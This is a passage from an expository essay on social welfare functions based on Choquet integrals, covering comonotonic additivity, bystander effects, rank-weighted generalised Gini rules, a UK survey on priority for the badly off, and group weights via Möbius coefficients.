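Schmeidler also gives a version that assumes continuity instead of monotonicity. *A Discrete Choquet Integral for Ordered Systems* (2011) gives a finite version that assumes positive homogeneity outright and characterises the Choquet formula for any numbers assigned to groups, including numbers that fall as a group grows. So the proof above could use continuity instead of monotonicity to extend homogeneity from fractions to all positive real numbers, but it would still need monotonicity to keep every person's weight from being negative.

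### The version for rankings

Miranda and colleagues prove a version for planners who can say which of two vectors is better without scoring them. The ranking must be complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic, and it must not treat all vectors as equally good. The main condition is comonotonic independence, which requires that if x, y and h all rank people in the same order, then x is at least as good as y exactly when x + h is at least as good as y + h. A ranking meets these conditions if and only if it comes from a Choquet integral, and only one capacity fits each such ranking.

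By continuity and monotonicity, each vector x is as good as some vector (c, ..., c) with equal entries. We call c the score of x. Let y be comonotonic with x and have score d. Adding y to both x and (c, ..., c) shows that x + y is as good as (c, ..., c) + y. Adding (c, ..., c) to both y and (d, ..., d) shows that (c, ..., c) + y is as good as (c + d, ..., c + d). So x + y has score c + d. This is comonotonic additivity, and the theorem for scores then completes the argument.

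The condition that some vectors are better than others makes c unique. Suppose two different constant vectors, each giving everyone the same utility, were tied. Adding their difference repeatedly would then tie all constant vectors. Every other vector lies between two constant ones, so monotonicity would tie all vectors, which the condition rules out.

With v(1) = v(2) = 0.3, (4, 0) is as good as (1.2, 1.2). Adding (2, 1) to both gives (6, 1) and (3.2, 2.2), which both score 2.5, so they remain tied. Adding (0, 4) instead gives (4, 4) and (1.2, 5.2), which score 4 and 2.4, so the tie breaks. Comonotonic independence allows this because (0, 4) ranks the two people in the opposite order to (4, 0).

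Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, used averages instead of sums. His axiom requires that if x is better than y, averaging each with h in the same proportions preserves the ranking, provided that x, y and h are comonotonic. Without that condition, this is the independence axiom of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the basis of expected utility theory. Because (6, 2) and (2, 6) are not comonotonic, the restricted axiom does not support the step in Harsanyi's argument that made (4, 4) no better than those two vectors, and the planner is free to prefer (4, 4). With weights of 0.3, (4, 4) scores 4 and the other two score 3.2.

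### The conditions as ethical claims

Giving the vector of ones a score of 1 fixes the unit of measurement. Together with the other conditions, this makes a vector's score the utility level that would be just as good as the vector if everyone had it. A planner who gives (6, 2, 4) a score of 3.4 would accept 3.4 for each person instead, even though this lowers total utility from 12 to 10.2.

Monotonicity limits how much inequality can matter. A planner may dislike the gap in (5, 1) but cannot prefer (1, 1), which is worse for person 1 and no better for person 2. Egalitarians who think levelling down is an improvement in one respect can still accept monotonicity, provided they agree that levelling down is never an improvement overall. The condition is also weak enough to let a planner give no weight to gains for the better-off, as maximin does.

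Comonotonic additivity is a much stronger claim. It implies that the value of a small gain depends on who receives it and who is ahead of them, but not on how far ahead. In (6, 2, 4), an extra unit for person 3 is worth 0.3, and it would be worth the same in (600, 2, 4), where person 3 is much further behind person 1. Miranda and colleagues describe such a gain as a gift that leaves the order of incomes unchanged, and its value may depend on both the recipient's position and who the recipient is.

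The economist John Weymark called his version of the axiom "weak independence of income source", which suggests a practical argument for it. Suppose people with higher wages also have higher pensions. If two wage reforms both keep this order, a planner can compare them without knowing the size of anyone's pension. If the second source of income is instead a benefit for people with low wages, the planner needs to know its size, because it may already offset the inequality in wages. The axiom treats these two cases differently, which seems right.

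Additivity is harder to justify when the two sources rank people in the same order but create different kinds of inequality. The vectors (0, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 3) are comonotonic, but one person is ahead of two others in the first and behind two others in the second. Suppose a planner measures inequality by the standard deviation. It is about 1.41 for each vector, but about 2.45 for their sum, (0, 3, 6), which is less than the two standard deviations added together (2.83). If the planner scores vectors by the mean minus half the standard deviation, the two vectors score about 0.29 and 1.29, and their sum scores about 1.78 instead of the 1.59 that additivity requires.

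This rule is monotonic for three people and respects common changes of scale, since doubling all utilities doubles the score and adding 5 to each utility adds 5 to the score. So a common scale of utility does not imply comonotonic additivity. The axiom also assumes that unequal gains offset each other only if they put different people ahead. Someone who thinks that person 2's place at the top of (0, 3, 3) partly makes up for a place at the bottom of (0, 0, 3) will reject the axiom.

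The axiom presupposes a common scale for everyone's utilities. *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (Timonin, 2018) shows this for the corresponding case of states of the world. If we multiply person 2's utilities by ten, (2, 1) becomes (2, 10) and is no longer comonotonic with (4, 0). Whether two gains offset each other then depends on the units we measure them in.

### Rules that violate one condition

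The sum of the square roots of utilities is monotonic but not comonotonically additive. It gives (4, 4) a score of 4, so additivity would require (8, 8) to score 8, but it scores only about 5.7. We could relabel the scores to remove this failure, but the ranking itself violates comonotonic independence. The vectors (4, 0) and (1, 1) are equally good, since √4 = √1 + √1. Adding 5 to everyone's utility turns them into (9, 5) and (6, 6), which score about 5.2 and 4.9. The unequal vector is now better, because the square root makes the same gap matter less among people who are well off. Many people find this change in ranking plausible, but a Choquet integral with a fixed capacity cannot produce it.

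A comonotonically additive rule can violate monotonicity. Suppose a rule scores two people's utilities by their mean minus c times the gap between them. Means add up, and so do the gaps of comonotonic vectors, so the rule is comonotonically additive for every c. But if c is above 1/2, the score can fall when one person gains and nobody loses. With c = 0.6, (0, 0) scores 0 and (1, 0) scores 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the capacity of each person alone would have to be −0.1. At c = 1/2 the rule is maximin, since the mean minus half the gap is the lower utility, and at c = 0 it is the mean.

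Ben Porath and Gilboa (1994), in *Linear measures, the gini index, and the income-equality trade-off*, study rules of this kind for more people, with incomes in place of utilities. Their rule subtracts from total income a number δ times the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people. Miranda and colleagues report that δ must be below 1/(n − 1) for every gain to count as an improvement. An extra unit for the richest person adds one to the total, but it also widens the gap with each of the n − 1 others by one. For two people the bound is 1, which is the same as c below 1/2 because the mean is half the total. For 101 people the bound is 0.01.

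Leximin meets all the conditions for rankings except continuity. Adding a vector that has the same order as both options changes their sorted lists by the same amounts, so the first place where the lists differ stays the same. Someone who favours leximin can therefore accept everything above about offsetting gains and still not use a Choquet rule. A constant score of zero meets monotonicity and comonotonic additivity, and fails only the requirement that the vector of ones score 1.

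### What defenders of weighted sums have to show

Weighted sums are additive for all vectors, so their defenders have to explain why (4, 4) should score no more than the sum of the scores of (4, 0) and (0, 4). The vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4) are anticomonotonic, meaning that no pair of people is ranked the same way in both. Principi and colleagues prove that, for finitely many people, a score that is additive for anticomonotonic vectors is additive for all vectors. If it is also monotonic, it is a weighted sum. Defenders of weighted sums therefore only have to justify additivity for anticomonotonic vectors.

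For Choquet rules, this follows directly. Let A and B be groups with no members in common. One vector gives one unit to each member of A and zero to everyone else, and a second does the same for B. These vectors are anticomonotonic. If the score of their sum equals the sum of their scores for all such groups, then v(A ∪ B) = v(A) + v(B), so the capacity v is additive.

The general proof does not assume a Choquet rule. Since x and −x are anticomonotonic and sum to zero, additivity for anticomonotonic pairs gives H(−x) = −H(x). If x and y are comonotonic, then x + y and −y are anticomonotonic and sum to x, so H(x) = H(x + y) − H(y), which is comonotonic additivity. For any other pair, we number the people and split each vector into a part that never falls along the list and a part that never rises. For example, (6, 2, 4) is (0, 0, 2) plus (6, 2, 2). The two rising parts are comonotonic with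 each other, as are the two falling parts, and a rising part is anticomonotonic with a falling one. H(x + y) is therefore the sum of the four parts' scores, which equals H(x) + H(y).

Principi and colleagues had expected the restriction to lead to another foundation for Choquet expected utility, and were surprised when it led back to ordinary expected utility. For social welfare, their result means that no rule can add up scores whenever gains offset each other and depart from weighted sums elsewhere. A planner who thinks that offsetting never matters must therefore use a weighted sum, and a critic of weighted sums must find at least one offsetting case where adding up is wrong. One such case seems to be two brothers taking turns at receiving a privilege, compared with one brother receiving it twice.

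### The influence of bystanders

The main objection to comonotonic additivity is that it allows people with nothing at stake to influence decisions, as they did under the blend of the mean and the minimum. The earlier three-person capacity, with v(1) = v(2) = 0.2, v(3) = 0.3, v(12) = 0.6 and v(13) = v(23) = 0.5, provides an example. A decision gives persons 1 and 2 either (26, 5) or (10, 15), and person 3 gets t in both cases.

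| Person 3's utility t | Score of (26, 5, t) | Score of (10, 15, t) | Lead of the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 10.7 | 11.0 | −0.3 |
| 30 | 16.7 | 17.0 | −0.3 |

The ranking reverses at t = 7. Persons 1 and 2 might reasonably ask why it should matter to them whether a third person has 6 or 8.

The ranking reverses because the weight on the worse-off of persons 1 and 2 depends on person 3's position. That weight is 0.4 if person 3 is below both of them and 0.5 if person 3 is above both. The better-off of the two has a weight of 0.2 either way. The second option gives the worse-off of the two 5 more and the better-off 11 less. The net change is 5(0.4) − 11(0.2) = −0.2 if person 3 is below them and 5(0.5) − 11(0.2) = 0.3 if person 3 is above them.

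Changes in person 3's utility t don't affect the comparison while t stays below 5 or stays above 10, so it makes no difference whether person 3 has 10 or a million. *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets* (2016) notes that the integral is a weighted sum within each ordering of the people. A bystander can therefore change a decision only by having a different rank, and only if that changes the weights of the people affected.

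Defenders of Choquet rules reply that rank is what should matter. If person 3 has nothing, persons 1 and 2 are both better off than somebody under either option. If person 3 has 30, one of them is the worst-off of the three, with either 5 or 10. Gajdos discusses an interpretation by Gilboa and Schmeidler that makes this precise. They treat a Choquet integral as a weighted sum, over all groups, of the utility of each group's worst-off member. In our example, the smaller groups' weights leave 0.1 for the group of all three. When t is 0, that group's worst-off member has 0 under both options. When t is 30, the second option raises this minimum from 5 to 10, which adds 0.5 to its score, so the first option goes from 0.2 ahead to 0.3 behind.

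Gilboa and Schmeidler connect such weights with envy. They suggest that in (0, 1, 1), person 1 may feel more than the sum of envy towards person 2 and envy towards person 3, and can complain that "Everyone is better off than I am". Person 2 could make this complaint in (26, 5, 30) but not in (26, 5, 0), where person 3 is worse off.

A defender of separability can answer that envy, if it hurts, already lowers the utility of the person who feels it, so including it in the capacity would count it twice. If it does not hurt, person 2 has a utility of 5 in both cases and is no worse off for being last. The defender will also ask how widely people should be compared, because if rank matters, a decision between two neighbours might depend on how well off people are in a country that neither has heard of.

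The point about double counting answers the argument from envy well, but it doesn't settle the argument from fairness. Someone can be treated unfairly without knowing or minding it, so a complaint about rank need not be a complaint about lost well-being. The point about distant strangers is stronger against rules for whole societies than against rules for bargaining. When three business partners divide a profit, each has a claim on the same pool, and it is natural to judge two partners' shares in light of the third's.

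Separable rules need not ignore distribution either. The sum of square roots favours equality and still ranks (26, 5, t) above (10, 15, t) for every t. But its ranking can change when everyone's utility rises by the same amount, as it did for (4, 0) and (1, 1), so its users must choose and defend a zero point for well-being before they can rank anything. The Kolm–Pollak rule, which ranks vectors by the sum of −e^(−u) over people's utilities u, is also separable and needs no zero point, but it depends on the unit of measurement. It ranks (1, 1) above (4, 0), yet when all these utilities are halved it ranks (2, 0) above (0.5, 0.5). Users of a Choquet rule need neither a zero point nor a particular unit, but they do need to know the bystanders' utilities. Weighted sums require none of this, but they assign no extra value when one gain makes up for another.

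## Rank weights: fairness without regard to names

The three-person capacity that let a bystander reverse a decision also treats people unequally. It ranks (6, 4, 2) above (6, 2, 4), so the planner would rather see the 4 go to person 2 than to person 3. Unless something justifies this preference, the rule should satisfy anonymity, which means giving the same score to any two vectors that contain the same utilities in a different order.

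Gajdos suggests thinking of the planner as a person behind a veil of ignorance. People who don't know whether they will be person 2 or person 3 have no reason to favour either. The argument works if the utilities include everything that matters. If person 2 did all the work, or has an unpaid claim on person 3, then the names stand for facts missing from the utilities, and it is no longer obvious that a fair planner should ignore them. Anonymity is easiest to defend when the planner knows nothing about people except how well off they are. This is the case with income statistics, and most of the rules in this section come from the study of income inequality.

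### From anonymity to rank weights

An anonymous rule gives the same score to vectors that differ only in the order of their utilities. The capacity v(S) of a group S is the score of the vector that gives 1 to each member of S and 0 to everyone else. If two groups are the same size, their vectors differ only in order, so their capacities are equal. We can therefore write v(S) = f(|S|/n), where f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1 and f never falls as the group grows.

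Conversely, if a group's capacity depends only on its size, the weight on each layer of utility depends only on how many people reach it, so names have no effect.

The k-th worst-off person joins the n − k people who are better off, and so has a weight of

f((n − k + 1)/n) − f((n − k)/n).

For a population of n people, only the values of f at 1/n, 2/n and so on matter. But defining f for every share between 0 and 1 gives a rule for every population size, which an ordinary capacity does not. These rules are replication invariant, because copying everyone ten times does not change the share of people who reach any given level.

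### Transfers from better-off to worse-off people

Anonymity alone does not favour equality. The rule that looks only at the best-off person is anonymous too.

Let w1, ..., wn be the weights from the worst-off person to the best-off. Suppose we move t units of utility from the j-th worst-off person to the i-th, where i is less than j, and nobody's rank changes. Each person keeps the same weight, so the score changes by t(wi − wj). If weights never rise with rank, the transfer never lowers the score.

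Suppose the weights rise somewhere, so that some person has a smaller weight than the next person up. If everyone is 10 units apart, moving 1 unit from the better-off of these two people to the worse-off preserves the order but lowers the score. Therefore, order-preserving transfers to worse-off people never lower the score of an anonymous Choquet rule if and only if its weights do not rise with rank. The rules that meet this condition are the generalised Gini rules. Ebert (1997), in *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare*, uses the strict version, in which weights fall at every rank and every such transfer raises the score.

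Since the weights are the steps of f, the condition means that each step is at least as large as the one before. This is equivalent to the capacity being convex, so these are also the anonymous rules under which offsetting gains never lower the total. The family includes the mean, maximin and every blend of the two.

### The Gini rule

The best-known member has f(p) = p². For three people, the weights are 1 − 4/9 = 5/9 for the worst-off, 4/9 − 1/9 = 3/9 for the middle person and 1/9 for the best-off. The vector (2, 4, 6) then scores

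2(5/9) + 4(3/9) + 6(1/9) = 28/9, or about 3.1.

The Gini index measures inequality as the average gap between two people drawn at random with replacement, divided by twice the mean. For (2, 4, 6), the nine possible draws have gaps that add up to 16, so the average gap is 16/9 and the index is (16/9)/8 = 2/9. Multiplying the mean by one minus the index gives 4(7/9) = 28/9, the score above.

Drawing people at random also explains the square. If a share p of the population has at least a given level of utility, the chance that two random people both have it is p². The score is therefore the expected utility of the worse-off of two random people. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank book, calls this number the Sen mean and describes the Gini index as the percentage by which the Sen mean falls short of the ordinary mean.

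If we draw d people instead of two, f(p) becomes p to the power d. The score is the mean when d is 1, and it approaches the minimum as d grows, because a large sample almost certainly includes the worst-off person. The exponent need not be a whole number, but it must be at least 1 for the weights not to rise with rank. Kleiber and Kotz (2002), in *A characterization of income distributions in terms of generalized Gini coefficients*, point out that several well-known generalisations of the Gini index are simple functions of the expected minimum of a random sample.

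| d | Weights from worst-off to best-off | Score of (2, 4, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 3.11 |
| 3 | 0.70, 0.26, 0.04 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 0.87, 0.13, 0.00 | 2.27 |
| 10 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 2.03 |

The approach to maximin is much slower in a large population. Among 1,000 people, the Gini rule gives the worst-off person a weight of about 0.002, only twice an equal share. If that person is Jones in the transmitter room, and he loses 10 units by being left there, a gain of 0.021 for each of the 999 viewers is enough to justify leaving him. Raising d raises the number of viewers needed, but for any fixed d some number is enough. Unlike the blend of the mean and the minimum, the Gini rule gives his rescue almost as much weight when a second victim is equally badly off, because the two worst-off people have almost the same weight.

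### Axioms that narrow the family

In *Generalized gini inequality indices*, Weymark (1981) starts with anonymity, continuity and approval of equalising transfers, then obtains the whole family by adding weak independence of income source, the axiom behind the example of wages and pensions.

Ebert had derived rank weights in 1988 without assuming additivity. He required that the ranking of vectors stay the same under a common change of unit or zero point, and that people with nothing at stake have no influence as long as all the vectors rank people in the same order. For three or more people, these conditions lead to rank weights when combined with anonymity, continuity and strong Pareto. The earlier rule that subtracts half the standard deviation from the mean does not use rank weights but meets all the other conditions for three people, so it must let the utility of someone with nothing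 at stake matter even when nobody's rank changes. A planner who dislikes that now has a reason, independent of wages and pensions, to accept comonotonic additivity.

Some rules take their weights from one sequence, whatever the number of people. The first number goes to the best-off person, the second to the next, and so on. The Gini rule uses 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, divided by their total so that the weights sum to 1. Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *A single-parameter generalization of the Gini indices of inequality*, show that adding replication invariance to such rules leaves only the powers of p.

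To prove this, let the first number be 1 and let A(k) be the sum of the first k numbers. A group of k people out of n has capacity A(k)/A(n). If copying everyone m times changes nothing, then A(mk)/A(mn) = A(k)/A(n). Taking k = 1 gives A(mn) = A(m)A(n), and the only functions that satisfy this and never decrease are powers, A(k) = k^d. The capacity is therefore (k/n)^d.

Using one sequence means that adding someone worse off than everybody else does not change the others' relative weights. This excludes the blend of the mean and the minimum, because the blend would transfer all of the previously worst-off person's extra weight to the newcomer.

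Ben Porath and Gilboa start with income distributions that have the same total and then extend their axioms to all distributions. According to Gajdos, the key axiom in their account of the Gini index is that a transfer of a given size between neighbours in rank is equally good wherever in the ranking it takes place. Each weight must then differ from the next by the same amount, as in 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. This allows f(p) = (1 − c)p + cp², and the score becomes mean × (1 − c × Gini index). The axiom does not determine c, so the planner still has to decide how much total income is worth giving up for more equality.

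### Linearity in envy

A planner might think that transfers matter more near the bottom. Tibiletti and Subramanian (2014), in *Inequality aversion and the extended Gini*, illustrate this with the incomes 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Under f(p) = p², moving 5 units from the richest person to the next richest raises the score from 22 to 22.4, and so does moving 5 units from the third poorest to the second poorest. Under f(p) = p³, the first transfer adds 0.24 and the second adds 0.72. (Tibiletti and Subramanian use slightly different weights, with the same result.)

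Gajdos turns this into a series of axioms:

- A1: Taking one unit from a person does equal harm whatever that person's rank.
- A2: Moving one unit between neighbours does equal good at every rank.
- A3: Shifting such a transfer one rank down adds the same amount of good at every rank.

The series continues in the same way, and each axiom implies the next. With f(p) = p³, the four possible transfers of 5 units between neighbours add 0.24, 0.48, 0.72 and 0.96 from top to bottom. These amounts rise in equal steps, so the rule satisfies A3 but not A2.

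Gajdos proves that, if f is smooth enough, a rule satisfies the k-th axiom exactly when f is a polynomial of degree at most k. We can write the score as a weighted sum of the utilities of each group's worst-off member. He also proves that a rule satisfies the k-th axiom exactly when groups of more than k people have zero weight in this sum. Under A1, only individuals can have nonzero weight, and under A2, only individuals and pairs can.

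Under f(p) = p² with three people, each individual has a weight of 1/9, each pair has a weight of 2/9, and the group of three has a weight of 0. The vector (0, 1, 1) scores 5/9 less than (1, 1, 1). Person 1's own loss accounts for 1/9, and each of the two pairs that include person 1 accounts for 2/9. If we interpret the pair terms as envy, person 1's envy of two people is the sum of their envy of each, which is what Gajdos means by linearity in envy.

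Under f(p) = p³, the loss is 19/27. Person 1's own loss contributes 1/27, each of the two pairs that include person 1 contributes 6/27, and the group of three contributes the remaining 6/27. This last term is the weight of person 1's complaint that everyone else is better off, beyond the complaints about each of them separately.

Gajdos hopes these axioms will help planners choose among the many generalised Gini rules. The first two probably do, because people have opinions about whether it matters who pays a tax and whether transfers do more good at the bottom, but hardly anyone will have an opinion about the fourth. *A controversial proposal concerning inequality measurement* (1988) suggests inferring the planner's preferences from existing taxes instead, on the principle that taxes should impose an equal sacrifice on everyone. Planners would then not need to introspect, but actual taxes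 also reflect lobbying and compromise.

### Rank or level

Rank weights don't depend on how badly off the worst-off person is. In (10, 50, 60), an extra unit for the worst-off person is worth 5/3 as much as one for the middle person under the Gini rule. In (1, 50, 60), the first person is close to destitution, but the ratio is still 5/3. Under the sum of square roots, the ratio is about 2.2 in the first case and 5.9 in the second.

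Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, regard this as the central mistake in rank weights. They also reasonably object that the weights ignore the size of differences in utility. For two people with utilities of 5 and 5.01, the Gini rule gives the worse-off person three times the weight of the other, just as it does when they have 1 and 100. If the person with 5 gains 0.02, the weights switch.

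The two approaches can also differ on which transfer does more good. If seven people have 10, 20, 40, 41, 42, 43 and 50, we can move one unit from the person with 20 to the person with 10, or from the person with 50 to the person with 40. The gap is 10 in both cases. Under the Gini rule, the second transfer is worth four times as much as the first, because it crosses four ranks instead of one. Under the sum of square roots, the first is worth more than five times as much as the second. With d = 4, the first transfer is also worth more under the rank rule, but adding one more person at 44 reverses this. It is hard to see why the people between 40 and 50 should make it more urgent to help someone with 40 than someone with 10.

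Tibiletti and Subramanian note that one way of favouring transfers lower down compares pairs of people the same number of ranks apart, while another compares pairs with the same income gap. To find common ground, they propose a weaker principle that applies only to pairs that match in both respects. Rank rules with d above 2 satisfy it, as does the sum of square roots. The principle does not apply to the seven people above, because their two pairs differ in rank distance.

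Rank weights have an advantage when people disagree about what counts as more inequality. Some think inequality stays the same if every income doubles, others if every income rises by the same amount. Ebert reports that questionnaire studies have found support for both views and for views in between, and that people's answers can depend on how high the incomes are. He shows that a rank-weighted ranking of distributions is compatible with all these views. Separable rules require a choice between the first two, because different separable rules suit each.

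Separable rules are better for combining regions or other subgroups. Suppose two people in one region have 2 and 6, and a third person elsewhere has 10. Under the Gini rule for two people, (2, 6) is as good as (3, 3). But (2, 6, 10) scores about 4.2 and (3, 3, 10) about 3.8, so replacing the region's distribution with an equally good one changes the national score. Ebert points out that rank rules avoid this only when all the weights are equal. A national planner who uses any other rank rule needs everyone's utility, not just one figure per region.

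Defenders of rank weights can reply to the prioritarians by transforming utilities first, so that the rule responds to level as well as rank. If we take square roots and then apply the Gini weights, an extra unit for the worst-off person in (10, 50, 60) is worth about 3.7 times as much as an extra unit for the middle person. In (1, 50, 60), it is worth about 9.8 times as much.

The reply works, but it loses two advantages of rank weights. Comonotonic additivity now holds for the square roots and not for the utilities, so the planner can no longer compare wage reforms without knowing people's pensions. The ranking also depends again on where zero utility is set, a choice that rank weights had made unnecessary. The defender could insist that the original numbers should already have included priority for the badly off, but then they measure the moral value of people's well-being rather than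 well-being itself, and somebody still has to choose the transformation. Either way, the defender has conceded that the level of well-being matters in its own right.

### A survey of the British public

In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked people how much priority the badly off should have. YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults in August 2025. Respondents first rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and saw how answers are distributed in the UK. They then rated the importance of moving someone up by one point from each level between 3 and 9, on a scale where moving someone from 2 to 3 counted as 100.

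The median answers fell steadily, to 49 for a move from 9 to 10. To summarise them, Layard and Oparina fitted a rule that makes the value of an extra point proportional to U^(−α), where U is the person's life satisfaction. An α of 0 gives the ordinary sum, and larger values give more priority to people at the bottom. They estimated α at 0.48, close to the 0.5 that gives the sum of square roots.

About 21% of respondents said that the questions made no sense at all. In this group α was −0.10, compared with 0.61 among those who said that the questions made complete sense. The result also depends on the method. Layard and Oparina compare it with a study in which Crispin Cooper and colleagues offered 300 UK adults gambles over life satisfaction. If moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, the gambles imply that moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth between about 2 and just over 12, compared with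 more than 50 in the direct survey.

The median answers conflict with both classical positions. An equal-weight sum would put every step at 100, and maximin would give no value to moving one person from 9 to 10 while others are at 0. But we cannot use these answers to decide between rank and level, because respondents considered only one distribution, in which people at higher levels also had higher ranks.

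The table compares the medians with the sum of square roots and with a rank rule that uses f(p) = 0.6p + 0.4p² and is applied to respondents' self-reported life satisfaction.

| Step | Median answer | Sum of square roots | Rank rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 to 4 | 83 | 84 | 96 |
| 4 to 5 | 80 | 74 | 93 |
| 5 to 6 | 72 | 67 | 86 |
| 6 to 7 | 69 | 62 | 77 |
| 7 to 8 | 60 | 57 | 63 |
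| 8 to 9 | 50 | 54 | 51 |
| 9 to 10 | 49 | 51 | 48 |

The square roots fit better in the lower half of the scale, but this is not evidence against rank weights in general. In a single distribution, each level corresponds to one position in the ranking, so some f reproduces any decreasing list of answers exactly. Layard and Oparina assume a sum of transformed utilities and estimate the transformation's curvature. They also assume anonymity, since their question is about helping "someone" and gives no other information about that person.

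To separate the two views, researchers would have to vary the distribution. They could tell half the respondents about a country where most people are at 3 and the other half about a country where most are at 8, then ask both groups how important it is to move someone from 5 to 6. The answers of respondents who care only about level should not depend on the country. Respondents who care about rank should value the move more in the second country, where a person at 5 is near the bottom.

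## Weights for groups: when it matters who is badly off

Rank weights depend only on how well off people are, but planners often know other relevant facts. One entry in a utility vector may stand for a city and another for a village, one business partner may have put in most of the money, or two people may depend on each other. A capacity that is not symmetric can reflect such facts because it can assign different numbers to groups of the same size.

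### Populations and claims

Suppose the three entries stand for regions with 50%, 30% and 20% of a country's population, and everyone within a region has the same utility. Applying the Gini rule to all the inhabitants gives the same score as a Choquet integral over the three regions, where v(S) is the square of the population share of S. Because the Gini rule treats all inhabitants alike, this capacity gives more weight to regions with more people. For example, v(12) = 0.8² = 0.64, while v(13) = 0.7² = 0.49. The vector (6, 2, 4) scores 2 + 2(0.49) + 2(0.25) = 3.48, and (6, 4, 2) scores 3.78, because more people live in region 2 than in region 3.

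Claims are harder to express. Suppose three partners provided 50%, 30% and 20% of a firm's capital and now have 10 units of utility to divide. Maximizing a sum weighted by these percentages gives everything to the first partner. If the capacity is the square of a group's share of the capital, an even split is best, with a score of 3.33 against 3.14 for (5, 3, 2). No capacity makes (5, 3, 2) the only best division. The integral is linear as long as the ranking of people by utility stays the same, so there is always a best division of a fixed total in which some group shares everything equally and everyone else gets nothing. Someone who wants shares proportional to investments therefore needs another kind of rule. Unequal weights instead express the judgement that a unit of utility counts for more when it goes to a person with a stronger claim.

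### The worst-off member of every group

The case of people who depend on each other is easier to see in the form that Gilboa and Schmeidler (1992), in *Additive Representation of Non-Additive Measures and the Choquet Integral*, gave to the integral, a weighted sum of the utilities of each group's worst-off member:

C(x) = sum over all groups S of m(S) × (lowest utility in S).

The numbers m(S) are the Möbius weights. A single person's weight is that person's capacity, m(1) = v(1). A larger group's weight is whatever part of its capacity the groups inside it do not already account for:

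m(12) = v(12) − v(1) − v(2)

m(123) = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3)

In general, m(S) is the sum of v(T) over all groups T inside S, including S itself, with a minus sign whenever S has an odd number of members more than T. For the three-person capacity used so far, this gives m(1) = 0.2, m(2) = 0.2, m(3) = 0.3, m(12) = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and m(123) = 1 − 1.6 + 0.7 = 0.1. The pairs 13 and 23 have a weight of 0. The score of (6, 2, 4) is then

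0.2(6) + 0.2(2) + 0.3(4) + 0.2(2) + 0.1(2) = 3.4,

as before.

The two forms always agree. If a vector gives 1 to the members of S and 0 to everyone else, a group's worst-off member has 1 when the whole group lies inside S and 0 otherwise. The sum is then the total Möbius weight of all groups inside S, which is v(S), the same value as the Choquet integral. When two vectors are comonotonic, each group has a member who is worst off in both, so the group's minima add up. The two forms therefore agree on every layer of a vector, and so on the whole vector.

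This explains why the planner prefers (6, 4, 2) to (6, 2, 4). Moving two units from person 3 to person 2 lowers the personal terms by 0.2, because person 3's own weight is 0.1 higher than person 2's. But it also raises the lower utility in pair 12 from 2 to 4, which adds 0.4. Persons 1 and 2 might be a couple, for example, with the planner counting the worse-off partner a second time on the couple's behalf.

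Möbius weights can also be negative. Suppose persons 1 and 2 are the only people who can look after a frail neighbour, who is not in the utility vector, and either of them can do it alone. A planner might use

0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 0.3x3 − 0.3 × min(x1, x2).

Starting from (1, 1, 1), ruining one carer lowers the score by 0.2, but ruining both lowers it by 0.7, which is more than the sum of the two separate losses. Under the earlier capacity, ruining either person 1 or person 2 lowers the score by 0.5, and ruining both lowers it by 0.7, which is less than the sum. When a pair has a positive weight, most of the damage is done once either member is badly off.

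The obvious objection to the carers' capacity is that the neighbour should have their own entry in the utility vector. That entry would reflect their suffering directly, and the planner would not need the negative weight. A group weight is easier to defend if the group's fate matters for a reason that no individual's utility reflects, such as the survival of a language with two speakers.

Monotonicity limits how negative the weights can be. Miranda and colleagues give the condition that, for any group and any person in it, the Möbius weights of all subgroups containing that person must add up to at least zero. This total is what the person adds to the group's capacity. In the carers' case, person 1 adds 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to any group that includes person 2, so a gain for either carer never lowers the score.

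### Impartiality and the choice of capacity

Anyone who accepts anonymity will object that a planner should not care more about one couple than about another. The strongest reply is that impartiality forbids only arbitrary differences. A simple test is whether we can state the capacity without naming particular regions or people. The regional capacity passes because each group's capacity is the square of its population share. If regions 1 and 2 swapped populations, they would swap weights too. A bonus for persons 1 and 2 as a couple also passes if every other couple gets the same bonus, but a bonus for two friends of the planner fails.

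It is less obvious that treating everyone equally on average is enough. The average of a person's weights over all possible orderings is the Shapley value, which Timonin's formula computes by dividing each group's Möbius weight equally among its members. Person 1 gets 0.2 + 0.2/2 + 0.1/3 = 1/3, person 2 gets the same, and person 3 gets 0.3 + 0.1/3 = 1/3. The three-person capacity therefore gives everyone the same average weight, but it is not symmetric. Person 3 could still complain, because if the planner has utilities of 2, 4 and 6 to hand out, every ordering with person 3 at the bottom is among the best, while an ordering with person 1 or 2 at the bottom is among the best only if person 3 is at the top.

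Someone must also choose the numbers in the capacity, and everyone affected has an interest in them. If the three partners know which agreements are possible, arguing about the capacity amounts to arguing about the money. They could settle the capacity before they know what there will be to divide, or leave it to an arbitrator, but neither approach determines which numbers are right. Symmetric rules only partly avoid this problem, as the choice of f showed, but nobody can tell in advance which person a higher weight on the bottom rank will help.

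### Convexity and the core

Under rank weights, a dislike of inequality came down to weights that do not rise with rank, which is the same as a convex capacity. Without symmetry these two conditions come apart, and convexity needs its own justification. Schmeidler's theorem on convex capacities provides one. It uses the core, which is the set of personal weight vectors that sum to 1 and give every group at least its capacity. Three statements are equivalent:

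- The capacity is convex.
- The score of every vector is its lowest weighted sum over the core.
- The score of a sum of two vectors is never less than the sum of their scores.

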